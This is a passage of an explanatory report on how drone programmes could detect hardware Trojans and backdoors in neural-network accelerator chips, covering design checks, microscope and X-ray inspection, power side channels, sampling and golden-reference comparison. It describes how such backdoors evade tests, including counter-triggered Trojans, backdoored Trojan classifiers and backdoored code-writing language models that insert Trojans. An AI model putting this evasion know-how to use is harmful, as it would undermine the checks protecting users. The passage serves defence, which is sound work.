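Until a foundry makes the chip, its design exists only as files. Engineers usually write it at register-transfer level (RTL), as text that describes how numbers move between storage cells and what happens to them on the way. Software translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them, then turns the netlist into the layout that the foundry uses.

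An inspector needs access to the design files. Only Qualcomm, or someone it trusts with its designs, can therefore check the design of the Black Widow's processor. A drone maker that builds its own FPGA circuit has the files and can check them itself. None of these checks can find a change made after the design leaves the designer.

| Check | What it compares | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
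| Simulation | The design's outputs with those of the network in software, on chosen inputs | The design and a trusted copy of the quantized network | Any Trojan that the chosen inputs do not trigger |
| Equivalence proof | Two descriptions of the circuit, for every possible input | A trusted description | Trojans in both descriptions; on a large design the proof may never finish |
| Information-flow tracing | The signals that can affect a result with those that should | The RTL or netlist, and a list of permitted paths | Trojans that use only permitted paths |
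| Trained classifier | The design with examples of clean and tampered ones | The RTL or netlist, and labelled examples | Trojans unlike the examples |

### A check that used one image

FINN, which turns a quantized network into an FPGA circuit, can check the circuit by comparing its output with a golden reference at selected steps. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this check uses a single input and resets the circuit's state each time. Their Trojan counted images and first acted on the fifth, so it stayed inactive during the check because the count never got past one.

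Researchers built six tampered versions of each of two accelerators and ran them on a small FPGA board. The table shows the share of pictures each version labelled correctly.

| Change to the logits | When | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
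| Swap two | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower one | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower one | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Running five images in a row without a reset would have triggered the backdoor in every version. A tester who measured only accuracy could easily overlook the change, because lowering one logit on every fifth image reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.9 percentage points. Comparing the logits with those of the same quantized network in software would show the change even when the label stayed the same.

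A tester can also run the circuit for much longer. The CIFAR-10 accelerator processed 1,995 images per second, about 80 times as many as a camera delivers at 25 frames per second. At that rate, a spare board could process 100 flying hours of video, or 9 million frames, in 75 minutes. Simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer would take far longer. The test is valid only if nobody resets the board during it. It still misses a counter set to trigger after the test ends, and it won't find a trigger such as a patch unless the test pictures contain it.

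*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ordinary simulation tests miss in an encryption chip design. The researchers changed one random bit of a netlist at a time and ran the existing tests. The tests caught 303 of 399 changes (76%), ranging from 53% in one part of the design to 92% in another. Some of the missed changes had no effect on the circuit's behaviour, and the tests caught between 80% and 93% of the changes that did affect it. New tests, written with the missed changes in mind, raised the share caught in the weakest part from 48% to 74% on a fresh sample of changes. These changes were random, whereas an attacker would put a Trojan in places the usual tests don't cover, so the same tests would probably do worse against one.

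### Proving that two descriptions match

Equivalence-checking software treats two descriptions of a design as logical formulas and searches for any input and stored state that would make their outputs differ, so the inspector does not have to choose the right test inputs. If the software proves that there are none, neither description contains a trigger that the other lacks. In the *FINN-Tro* case, an inspector could compare the generated circuit with one from a trusted source or with a formal description of the quantized network.

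Equivalence checking software cannot always finish the proof. When Park and colleagues applied it to the 96 changes that their tests had missed, it proved 19 harmless and 22 real, but could not decide the other 55. Those were single parts of a chip, and a whole accelerator is much larger. Inspectors can make the proof easier by checking only a limited number of steps ahead, but they will then miss a Trojan that counts past that limit before it activates.

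Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, found a way to do without a trusted description. They compare two copies of the same suspect design. From a certain moment both copies receive the same inputs, but the proof software may give each copy any past it likes. If the design contains a counter, the software can put one copy at the point of triggering and leave the other far from it, and their behaviour then differs. The check has three steps:

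1. Find every storage cell and output that the inputs can affect within one clock cycle, and prove that these are the same in both copies.
2. Assume that they are the same, move one cycle further into the circuit, and repeat until no new cells or outputs turn up.
3. List any cells and outputs that the inputs never reach, because a Trojan that runs independently of the inputs could be there.

A failed proof shows the engineer which cells differ. The method caught all 28 tampered encryption designs in the test, 27 through a failed proof and one through the list in the last step. Each proof took one to three seconds. One of the tampered designs had a counter that started at reset and later flipped a bit of the output, much like the Trojan in *FINN-Tro*. The method also raised two false alarms on clean versions of the designs, and the researchers resolved both by hand.

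The method of Duque Antón and colleagues compares two copies of a design and works when the answer to one input does not depend on earlier inputs. An image classifier should fit, since the last picture should not affect the label of this one, so the method should find *FINN-Tro*'s counter. But an accelerator also stores weights and pieces of the current picture, which properly affect the result, and an engineer would have to rule out each of these as the cause of a difference between the copies. A programmable chip like the QRB5165 is closer to a processor, and Duque Antón and colleagues leave processors to future work. They also excluded three designs whose triggers depend only on the current input. The method would probably miss a trigger such as a patch on a truck, because both copies would receive the same picture and produce the same wrong label.

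### Tracing what can reach the scores

Information-flow tracing starts from an important signal and works back through everything that can affect it. Park and colleagues used it on a part of their encryption chip that needs a number no outsider can choose. In the older design, the trace led to a register that the connected computer could write to. In the newer design, it led only to the random number generator, though they did not check one special case.

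On an accelerator, the trace would start from the logits. The picture, the weights and a few settings should be able to affect them, but the number of pictures processed so far should not. A trace of the last layer in *FINN-Tro* would lead back to such a count. The inspector would still have to distinguish it from the many harmless counters that accelerators use to track positions in a picture or in memory.

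The attack in *HAMLOCK* would be harder to spot this way, because neurons affect the final scores (logits) in every neural network. If the chip can run only one network, a wire from an early layer straight to the logits might look suspicious. In a general-purpose chip, the same circuits process all the layers, so the connection would look normal. Duque Antón and colleagues add that flow-tracking methods detect only particular kinds of harm, such as a leaked key.

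### What 98.66% precision is worth

A trained classifier needs no trusted copy of the design. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan et al., 2025) converts RTL into a graph in which points represent signals and operations, and lines represent the dependencies between them. A graph neural network then labels the whole design as clean or tampered. The best version caught 92.30% of tampered designs (its recall), and 98.66% of its alarms were real (its precision).

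Precision depends heavily on how many of the tested designs contain a Trojan. In the dataset, which includes encryption circuits and small processors, 40 of the 51 designs did. The more stable quantity is the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of clean designs that the classifier flags. With precision $P$, recall $r$, and $N_t$ tampered and $N_c$ clean designs,

$$f = r \cdot \frac{N_t}{N_c} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

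If half the designs had been clean, $f$ would be 1.25%. With the actual counts of 40 and 11, it is about 4.6%. Suppose someone runs the classifier on 100,000 designs, and one in 1,000 is tampered with (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one).

| | If the dataset were balanced | With the actual dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered designs flagged, out of 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Clean designs flagged, out of 99,900 | about 1,250 | about 4,550 |
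| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 2% |

For a drone programme with one chip to check, an alarm would raise the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 2%. That could justify a closer look, but not rejecting the chip. The 2% is also uncertain because it is based on only 11 clean designs. A classifier that flagged none of the 11 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence.

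*TrojanLoC* uses a far larger collection, with more than 17,000 tampered designs, and reports that its own classifier scored 0.99 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But about 80% of the designs in this collection are tampered too, and the language model GPT-4.1 inserted all the Trojans, so a classifier may partly have learned patterns specific to that model's Trojans. An older classifier, TrojanSAINT, correctly classified about 80% of the designs it could process, but an inspector could do about as well by calling every design tampered.

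The classifier may also have its own backdoor. In *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra considered an inspector who pays another company to train the classifier or downloads a ready-made one. Their original classifier judged 98.5% of ordinary circuits correctly. The backdoored versions were only slightly less accurate overall, but the most effective one misjudged every circuit that carried the attacker's mark, a change of fewer than 25 gates that leaves the circuit's function the same. An inspector who trains the classifier in-house avoids this attack, but may still depend on others for training examples.

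### Language models as reviewers

Engineers have also started using general language models to review RTL. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of small modules, with one correct module and one buggy module in each pair. The models saw one module at a time, along with its specification. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the 12 models rejected between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 59% of the correct modules. Even the lowest rate would mean three or four false alarms in a clean design of 200 such modules.

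These were mostly ordinary mistakes by code-writing models, in modules of 6 to 134 lines, and nobody had tried to hide them.

Park and colleagues planted one-line flaws that broke a security rule but that the functional tests didn't catch, then directed Claude Opus 5.5 to the part of the design with the flaw. It found the flaw in all 20 sessions on the part that verifies signatures, but in only 3 of 20 on the part that protects secret keys. Formal checks caught all the key-protection flaws, although the researchers had added one of those checks for the experiment. When asked simply to review a whole design with older, real flaws, the model found one flaw in three of six sessions and another in one of six. Finding a flaw is harder when the reviewer doesn't know where to look, as is the case with a suspected Trojan.

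Language models score higher when asked directly about Trojans. GPT-4o judged 94% of the designs in *TrojanLoC* correctly, but the earlier warnings about that collection apply here too. The language model in *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) reported vulnerabilities in modules that had no known weakness.

### Building the design twice

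Language models now also write RTL, so they are another design tool that somebody could tamper with. *RTLGuard* (2026) warns that chip companies may rely on models fine-tuned elsewhere, whose training history they cannot verify. According to *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), backdoored models inserted Trojans in 89% of attempts on average, and a defence applied while the model generates code reduced this to under 2%.

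Whoever controls a design tool can also control the checks built into it, so even a longer version of FINN's own test would be unreliable if it came from the same compromised installation. The drone maker could instead install a fresh copy of FINN on another computer, build the same network again and compare the generated code. The Trojan from *FINN-Tro* would appear as extra lines. This comparison would reveal the Trojan if a rogue employee had altered one company's copy, but not if someone had tampered with the public version, because both builds would then contain it.

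A different tool, such as the open-source hls4ml, avoids that problem. Its circuit would have a different structure, so the inspector would have to compare the two circuits' logits instead of their code, either by running many images through both or by proving that the logits match.

Comparing the design with a clean second build from FINN would also make the Trojan's extra logic easy to see. Ahmed and colleagues argue that measuring size and power would hardly reveal the Trojan. They seem to be right about power, since all six tampered MNIST versions used slightly less than the original. But those six also needed between 850 and 922 more lookup tables, the small blocks that make up an FPGA's logic, than the original's 13,743. Without a clean build of the same network for comparison, this increase of more than 6% would be almost impossible to notice.

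Ahmed and colleagues leave verification checkers to future work, so none of these remedies has been tested against their Trojan yet. A second build with another tool also protects only the steps that the two tools do differently. FINN passes its code to AMD's Vitis software, which turns it into a circuit, so if the other tool also used Vitis, tampering there would affect both versions.

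## Inspecting the finished chip

An inspector can look for changes the foundry made by taking a finished chip apart and comparing its circuit with the layout the designer sent. For the Black Widow's processor, Qualcomm would have to supply the layout or do the inspection itself. An inspector without a layout can only compare one chip with another, which may expose a swapped part but not a change that every copy shares.

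### Comparing the circuit with the layout

Designers build most of a digital circuit from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that each do one simple logic operation. The foundry offers a library with hundreds of types of cell, and the layout records which type belongs in each place. An inspection with an electron microscope checks the cells one by one:

1. Thinning: technicians remove the chip's housing, then grind and etch the silicon from the back until they reach the layer with the transistors. The chip never works again.
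2. Imaging: the microscope takes thousands of pictures of this layer. Vias, the small vertical metal connections in each cell, appear as bright dots.
3. Stitching: software joins the pictures into one large image and lays it over the layout, correcting for small shifts.
4. Matching: the software cuts out each cell, turns it to a standard orientation, and compares it with a reference picture of the type that the layout gives for that place.
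5. Review: a person examines every cell that the software flags, since dirt or a bad join between pictures can make a genuine cell look wrong.

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on chips from four manufacturing generations, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means finer structures. The image of the 65 nm chip consisted of 4,225 pictures and covered about 571,000 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells.

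The chips already existed because Moos had designed them for his doctoral research, so he changed the layout files instead. His colleagues then searched for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, they found 37 of 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million.

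Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a new matching method and counted 24 changes, six per chip, in which one standard cell replaced another. The other 16 may have involved filler cells, which occupy empty space and perform no logic, but neither account explains the difference.

| Chip | Changed cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
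|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

Puschner and colleagues used the first cell of each type as the reference image, so any dirt on that cell affected every later comparison. Dorschel and colleagues line up 50 cells of each type and keep only the vias that appear in most of them. Their software flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the type in the layout. This worked badly on the 65 nm images, where the software misidentified bright specks as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

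Analysing the 28 nm images took about a day on a laptop, mostly to find the vias. Human review could take longer on a bigger chip. If an accelerator had 30 million cells (an assumed figure) and the 2023 rate of about one false alarm per 3,000 cells held, a reviewer would face about 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take about 170 hours.

### Cells that look the same

Finding all 24 changes is a good result, but the sample is so small that a method that misses 12% of changes would have about a 5% chance of finding them all. More importantly, Dorschel and colleagues describe the replacements in the 2023 test as random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would pick cells that resemble each other.

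To count such cells, they compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that match. The 28 nm library had five pairs with a score of 1, meaning all their vias match, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. The 65 nm library had none, but its closest pair scored 0.97.

Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites, such as buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, and inverters, which turn 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s. On the 28 nm chip, some buffers and inverters have their vias in exactly the same places, so sharper pictures of the same layer would not distinguish them by their vias. Other microscope techniques can show how the manufacturer chemically treated the silicon, which might distinguish some of these cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to apply to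 a whole chip.

They also showed that replacing a few cells in the design files of a small processor could give every program full access rights, including to memory reserved for the operating system. This took two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. Nobody manufactured the altered processors. On a drone, a flaw like this could let an ordinary program interfere with the recognition software, though the attacker would first need to get a program onto the drone.

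A backdoor that makes a chip mislabel a truck only when a certain patch is in view needs more than two or three swapped cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect any Trojan with a trigger to need many more. The circuits in *HAMLOCK* are tiny, but they add new gates, so an inspection that checks every cell should reveal logic where the layout has only filler or empty space. The backdoors that matter most for a drone's labels are therefore probably easier to find this way than the crude one in the processor.

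Chip designers can avoid the problem of lookalike cells by leaving them out of the design. In the 28 nm processor, Dorschel and colleagues barred the design software from using the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. This increased the area by 0.013%, the power by 0.022% and the delay by 0.047%. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of the barred cells, but the comparison would catch the replacement because nothing in the design would look like it. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so a drone maker that buys a finished chip can only ask whether the designer did.

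### What the comparison assumes

The method has two limits that matter for drones. It cannot detect a Trojan that was already in the design, like the one Ahmed and colleagues tested, because the chip then matches its layout. With an FPGA, the inspection also covers only the blank chip, not the configuration file.

Second, current accelerators generally have features smaller than 28 nm. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) reports that chips could by then have dozens of layers and features of about 10 nm or less. Dorschel and colleagues predict that smaller cells will resemble each other even more, because the average similarity between cells rose from 0.37 at 40 nm to 0.5 at 28 nm, though they had only one 28 nm library. They are optimistic that their matching method would work on finer chips as long as the vias remain visible,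 but nobody has shown this on a drone's processor.

The researchers also restricted the attacker to swapping cells from the foundry's own library. A foundry willing to alter the manufacturing process could make other changes, some of which are invisible in ordinary microscope images.

### How many chips to destroy

Because the inspection destroys the chip, it can only ever cover a sample. Suppose a share $p$ of a large supply contains a Trojan, and an inspector picks $n$ chips at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one tampered chip is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%, the inspector needs

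$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the result is 28.4, which rounds up to 29 chips. With $p = 0.01$, it rounds up to 299. The middle column of the table is for an inspection that never misses a Trojan. The last column is for one that detects only half of the tampered chips it examines, roughly the rate at which the 2023 test found changes at 28 nm.

| Share of chips with a Trojan | Samples with perfect inspection | Samples if it misses half |
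|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out misses that another sample can't correct. Another sample can help if a hair covered the tampered cell in the first. But if the inspector misses a Trojan because its cells look like legitimate ones, every copy will pass for the same reason, and destroying more chips won't help.

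A drone programme buys a limited number of chips, but this only slightly reduces how many an inspector must destroy to find a tampered one. If 2,500 drones had one processor each and 25 of those processors were tampered copies, the inspector would still have to destroy about 280 processors, or one in nine, for a 95% chance of finding a tampered copy, and few programmes would accept that loss.

The required sample size depends heavily on where the attacker tampered with the chip's production. A foundry prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil, and uses the same masks for many chips. An altered mask changes every chip made with it, so $p$ is 1 and one sample is enough if the inspection can recognise the Trojan. A careful inspector would still examine several chips in case of dirt, and sample again whenever the foundry changes its masks.

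An attacker who intercepts a shipment affects far fewer chips. If the attacker intercepted 20 of the programme's 2,500 chips, a random sample of 29 would contain none of them about 79% of the time. Sampling each delivery separately works better. If an attacker has replaced all 100 boards in one delivery, opening any one of them reveals the swap. If the attacker replaced only five, the inspector would have to destroy 45 of the 100 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To detect small numbers of swapped parts, a buyer therefore needs a test that leaves the chip working.

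### Measuring power and emissions

Power use is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that reveals something about what a chip is doing. A tester feeds the same inputs to many chips and records their power draw or electromagnetic emissions. A Trojan's extra gates draw a little current, sometimes even while it is dormant. This test leaves the chip intact, so in principle it can cover every chip in a delivery.

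Most such tests compare the measurements with those of a golden chip. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *TroLLoc* that this is impractical if the foundry is the suspect, because the foundry made every chip of that design. An inspector could instead record the power use of a few chips, then take them apart and check them under a microscope, which destroys them. If the chips match the layout, the recordings can serve as the reference for the rest.

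Manufacturing variation makes the comparison harder because genuine copies of a chip also draw different amounts of power. Suppose they vary by 2% around the average (an invented figure) and the Trojan adds 0.01%, as the larger *HAMLOCK* circuit did on its biggest accelerator. The Trojan's effect is 1/200 of the normal variation. A tester would have to average over 40,000 chips, or 200 squared, to reduce the uncertainty in the average to the size of the effect. Measuring smaller parts of the chip separately would make the Trojan easier to detect.

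Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a model to predict a chip's power use from the previous 50 measurements. They trained it only on recordings from Trojan-free circuits, so large prediction errors suggest that the circuit differs in some way. The recordings came from an encryption circuit and a serial communication circuit on FPGA boards.

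To simulate dormant Trojans, the researchers added random noise to the Trojan-free recordings. The method was 92.2% accurate with noise at 5% of peak power, 80.2% at 3%, and 55.7% at 1%, which is close to chance if half the recordings were clean. Even 80.2% accuracy would be hard to use in practice, because the test would flag about one clean chip in five if errors were equally common among clean and infected chips.

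Real Trojans do not behave like random noise, as Senevirathne and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures could be too high or too low. The method also needs Trojan-free recordings for training and some labelled examples of tampered circuits to set the alarm threshold. Data from two boards cannot show how well the method works despite the variation among thousands of manufactured chips. The 3% level is also far above the share of power that most of the *HAMLOCK* circuits would use, although peak power and total power are slightly different measures.

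A test that compares a chip with itself needs no golden reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) used statistics to look for separate groups among a chip's electromagnetic emissions. On encryption circuits with four different Trojans, this clearly separated emissions with an active Trojan from those without one. However, the tester presumably has to trigger the Trojan first, because otherwise the emissions would form only one group.

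The most accessible option for a drone maker may be to measure many chips of one type and flag those that differ from the rest. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes external tests of this kind, which require access to the chip's pins but no help from the designer. They can reveal recycled, relabelled or counterfeit parts. Age and temperature can also change the measurements, so a chip that differs from the rest has not necessarily been tampered with.

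This kind of screening could find the five swapped boards in a delivery of 100 without destroying any. It would not detect an altered mask, because every chip would have the same Trojan and none would stand out. The microscope could reveal an altered mask but destroys each chip it examines, so a programme that could afford both methods would use it on one or two chips from each mask set and measure all the others.

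### X-ray images of the wiring

The microscope pictures in the 2023 test show only the lowest layers of the chip. X-rays can pass through the chip, so X-ray imaging can also show the wiring above. In ptychography, the most precise X-ray imaging method, a narrow beam moves across the sample in small, overlapping steps. A detector records how the beam scatters at each step, and a computer works out the structure that would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

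Levi and Aeppli's team first tried X-ray imaging on an Intel processor that cost about $50 (*The Naked Chip*, 2022). They had to cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide because the X-rays could not get through anything much thicker than about 30 micrometres. They later avoided the cutting by tilting the chip and rotating it in the beam, a method called laminography. They then put a small flaw in the design file of a 16 nm chip and compared the file with the X-ray image. The mismatch was immediately obvious, but the team had chosen the flaw, and one example is little evidence of how often the method would miss a change.

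The main obstacle to X-ray inspection is slow scanning. A square 0.3 mm wide took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, and an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19 nm. At the same rates, a chip one centimetre square would take nearly four years at the coarser resolution and more than 400 years at the finer one, assuming the smaller area was also square. Levi and Aeppli write that mapping a complete processor takes "more than a day", but their own figures imply a much longer time. They expected better X-ray sources and optics to increase the available X-rays by up to 10,000 times. If scanning time fell in proportion, the 400 years would shrink to about 16 days.

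The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that the resolution of chip images improved from 15 nm in 2017 to 4 nm in 2024. The researchers imaged a sample less than 5 micrometres wide that they had cut out of the chip. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi says that after a few upgrades there is "no real barrier" to reverse-engineering whole chips this way as a service. The record shows that this level of detail is achievable, but not that anyone can scan an entire accelerator in a practical time.

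These scans also need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Few exist, and a drone programme would have to book time on one. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built a laboratory alternative around an electron microscope. They recorded a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres in a 130 nm chip, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. They think two hours might have been enough. This is a big improvement for a laboratory machine, but the region is smaller than a grain of fine dust, and the chip's wires are much thicker than those in a current AI chip.

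Researchers call X-ray imaging non-destructive because they can scan the sample again, but preparing the chip can leave it unfit to go back into a drone. For laminography, the chip must first be polished down to a thickness of 20 micrometres, the trade site HEXUS reported in 2019. Fonseca and colleagues ground theirs down until only six circuit layers and a thin film of silicon remained. *BeST* (2026) describes scanning a small commercial 40 nm chip, also thinned from the back, at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The 2022 paper on the X-ray spectrometer states that the chip stops working during preparation. Unless that changes, X-ray inspection uses up chips just as the microscope does, and the inspector needs the same number of samples.

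### Leaving no room for a Trojan

A designer can also make the layout harder to tamper with by packing it tightly. This leaves less of the empty space that most Trojans need for their gates, fewer free tracks for their wires, and less timing slack to absorb the delay from the extra logic.

Packing the cells densely is not enough to keep out a Trojan. Wang and colleagues note that one known Trojan needs only 20 placement sites, the small slots into which cells fit, and that even a very dense layout has that many free. Adding filler cells to the gaps doesn't help much either, because the foundry can remove most of them without affecting the chip's function. It could also rearrange the genuine cells to make room.

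*TroLLoc* combines a dense layout with logic locking. The design software adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which a trusted party loads into the chip after manufacture. Without the key, the foundry cannot fully work out what the circuit does, which makes it harder to decide where to put a Trojan or which parts can be safely removed. Wang and colleagues tested protected layouts by trying to insert Trojans and by using machine learning to guess the key. They report that the layouts withstood both attacks, with a reasonable loss of performance. The test designs came from two research competitions and were not neural network accelerators.

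A locked, tightly packed layout would make it difficult to add a circuit like those in *HAMLOCK* at the foundry. However, Wang and colleagues consider only Trojans that add something to the chip, and swapping a buffer for an inverter takes up no extra space. A designer worried about both kinds of attack would also have to exclude the lookalike cells. None of this protects a chip already on sale, and a drone maker that buys a commercial processor has no say in how Qualcomm or NVIDIA arranges its cells.

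## Checking the chip's answers against a trusted computation

A drone maker that cannot inspect its processor can still check whether it computes correctly by running the same quantized network on a trusted computer, the golden reference, and comparing the results. This works on finished commercial chips, leaves them intact, and requires no design files from Qualcomm or NVIDIA.

### Running the same network twice

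Testers learn more from comparing logits than from comparing labels. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan replaces a few weights, which slightly changes the logits for ordinary pictures too. In the earlier example, a replaced weight raised the car logit of an ordinary picture from 3.2 to 3.36. With a step size of 0.05, the stored integer changes from 64 to 67. The label is still "truck", but an exact comparison of the logits reveals the tampering even without the attacker's patch in the picture.

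The comparison can reveal a Trojan only if it is active during the test. Warnecke's does nothing until the attacker loads the replacement weights, so a test on delivery would find no difference. The drone maker would have to repeat the test while the drone is in service. Chips with the other Trojans described earlier would also pass unless something triggered the Trojan during the test.

Suppose a tester compares the results for 10,000 pictures and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

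$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003,$$

so the tester can be 95% confident that the chip gets at most 0.03% of similar pictures wrong. At 25 frames per second, that would still allow 27 wrong frames an hour.

The 0.03% figure does not apply to pictures with a trigger that the test set lacks. Clements and Lao likewise considered normal test data very unlikely to reveal their Trojan. The pictures also need to be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames cover less than seven minutes of video and are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate scenes.

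An attacker's trigger is most likely to appear in video from real missions. If a drone saved each frame exactly as the accelerator received it, together with the accelerator's output, a computer on the ground could repeat the calculation after the drone landed. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 × 640 pixels is about 1.2 MB, so a 40-minute flight would produce 74 GB. Ordinary video compression would save space but alter the pixels, so the results would no longer match exactly. Saving a random tenth of the frames would reduce the total to about 7 GB. The check would come too late for the soldiers who relied on that flight, and a drone that was shot down would leave no data to check.

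A mismatch does not identify the trigger, as Warnecke and colleagues point out, but running the frame again can narrow down the cause. An error from a stray particle flipping a bit will probably not recur, while one from a Trojan reacting to something in the picture should recur, including on other chips with the same Trojan. A Trojan triggered by a counter may not activate on the second run, so one correct repeat does not rule out a Trojan.

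### When honest chips disagree

Two untampered chips often produce different numbers for the same computation, so a mismatch alone does not prove tampering. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so a chip rounds as it adds, and the order of the additions affects the total. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 10,000 equal products should add up to exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905.

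Such small differences rarely change a label, but Möller and colleagues showed that someone who supplies the network can make them do so. All the chips in this attack are genuine. The attacker alters the network so that its two highest logits for one chosen picture are almost tied, and rounding differences between GPUs then change which label it gives. A developer could test the picture on an office computer and see the right label, then get the wrong one from the device in the field.

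They tested three image classifiers on five NVIDIA devices, using 100 randomly chosen pictures for each pair of devices. They report success rates above 94% for every pair except an ordinary A100 and an A100 partitioned by software. On one of the three networks, those two gave bit-for-bit identical results, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

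This is a poor way to attack live video, because each backdoor works for one exact picture. Success stayed above 50% with up to four chosen pictures in the same network, but larger sets made the attack ineffective. The backdoors also stopped working reliably when the researchers added noise of more than about 1,000 units in the last digit, which is roughly 0.01% of a 32-bit number's value. Two successive frames of the same truck differ by more than this limit, since a single brightness step in an 8-bit picture is about 0.4% of the full range.

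The attack matters more to a tester because it means a mismatch can come from the network instead of the chip. The logits can help tell the two apart. If the top two are nearly tied and the chips differ only in the last digits, rounding is the likely cause. A *HAMLOCK* circuit, by contrast, adds a large fixed amount to one logit.

Möller and colleagues recommend training the network a little further before using it. After one training step on clean data, 0% to 6% of the backdoors still worked, depending on the network. Running a 32-bit network partly in a shorter format left 10% to 25% of them working. Processing several pictures at once stopped some backdoors completely and hardly affected others.

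Integer arithmetic removes the main cause of these differences. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the chip's reserved space. Two untampered chips running the same 8-bit network should therefore agree exactly if they also handle every other step the same way. But after each layer, a chip scales large sums back down to 8 bits, and one chip may round 64.5 up to 65 while another rounds it to the nearest even number, 64. Some layers may also still run in floating point.

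Chips can also give different results in rare cases. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites tests in which dividing a positive integer by zero produced 4,294,967,295 on an NVIDIA chip, 0 on an Apple chip, and the original number plus one on an AMD chip. A detector should never divide by zero, but a tester who wants exact agreement needs the chip company's rules for rounding and overflow, or a simulator that follows them. Möller and colleagues tested only floating-point formats, so the advantage of integers here is inferred from the arithmetic, not measured.

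### Checking a product without repeating it

Running the network twice doubles the work. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a cheaper way to check matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Suppose $A$ contains the numbers that enter a layer, $B$ contains the weights, and the chip returns $C$ as their product. The checker picks a random column of numbers $r$ and computes

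$$A(Br) \quad \text{and} \quad Cr.$$

If $C = AB$, then $A(Br) = Cr$ for every column vector $r$. The checker never has to multiply $A$ by $B$, because it multiplies $A$ by the single column $Br$ instead.

For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose a tampered chip returns 52 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner.

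- With $r = (1, 1)$, $Br$ is $(11, 15)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(41, 93)$, but $Cr$ is $(41, 95)$. The mismatch exposes the error.
- With $r = (1, 0)$, $Br$ is $(5, 7)$, and both $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are $(19, 43)$. The check misses the error because the zero cancels the column that contains it.

A random column of zeros and ones misses a wrong product at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose $C$ has an error in column $k$, and fix every entry of $r$ except the $k$th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for only one of the two choices. In the example, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ miss the error, while $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ catch it.

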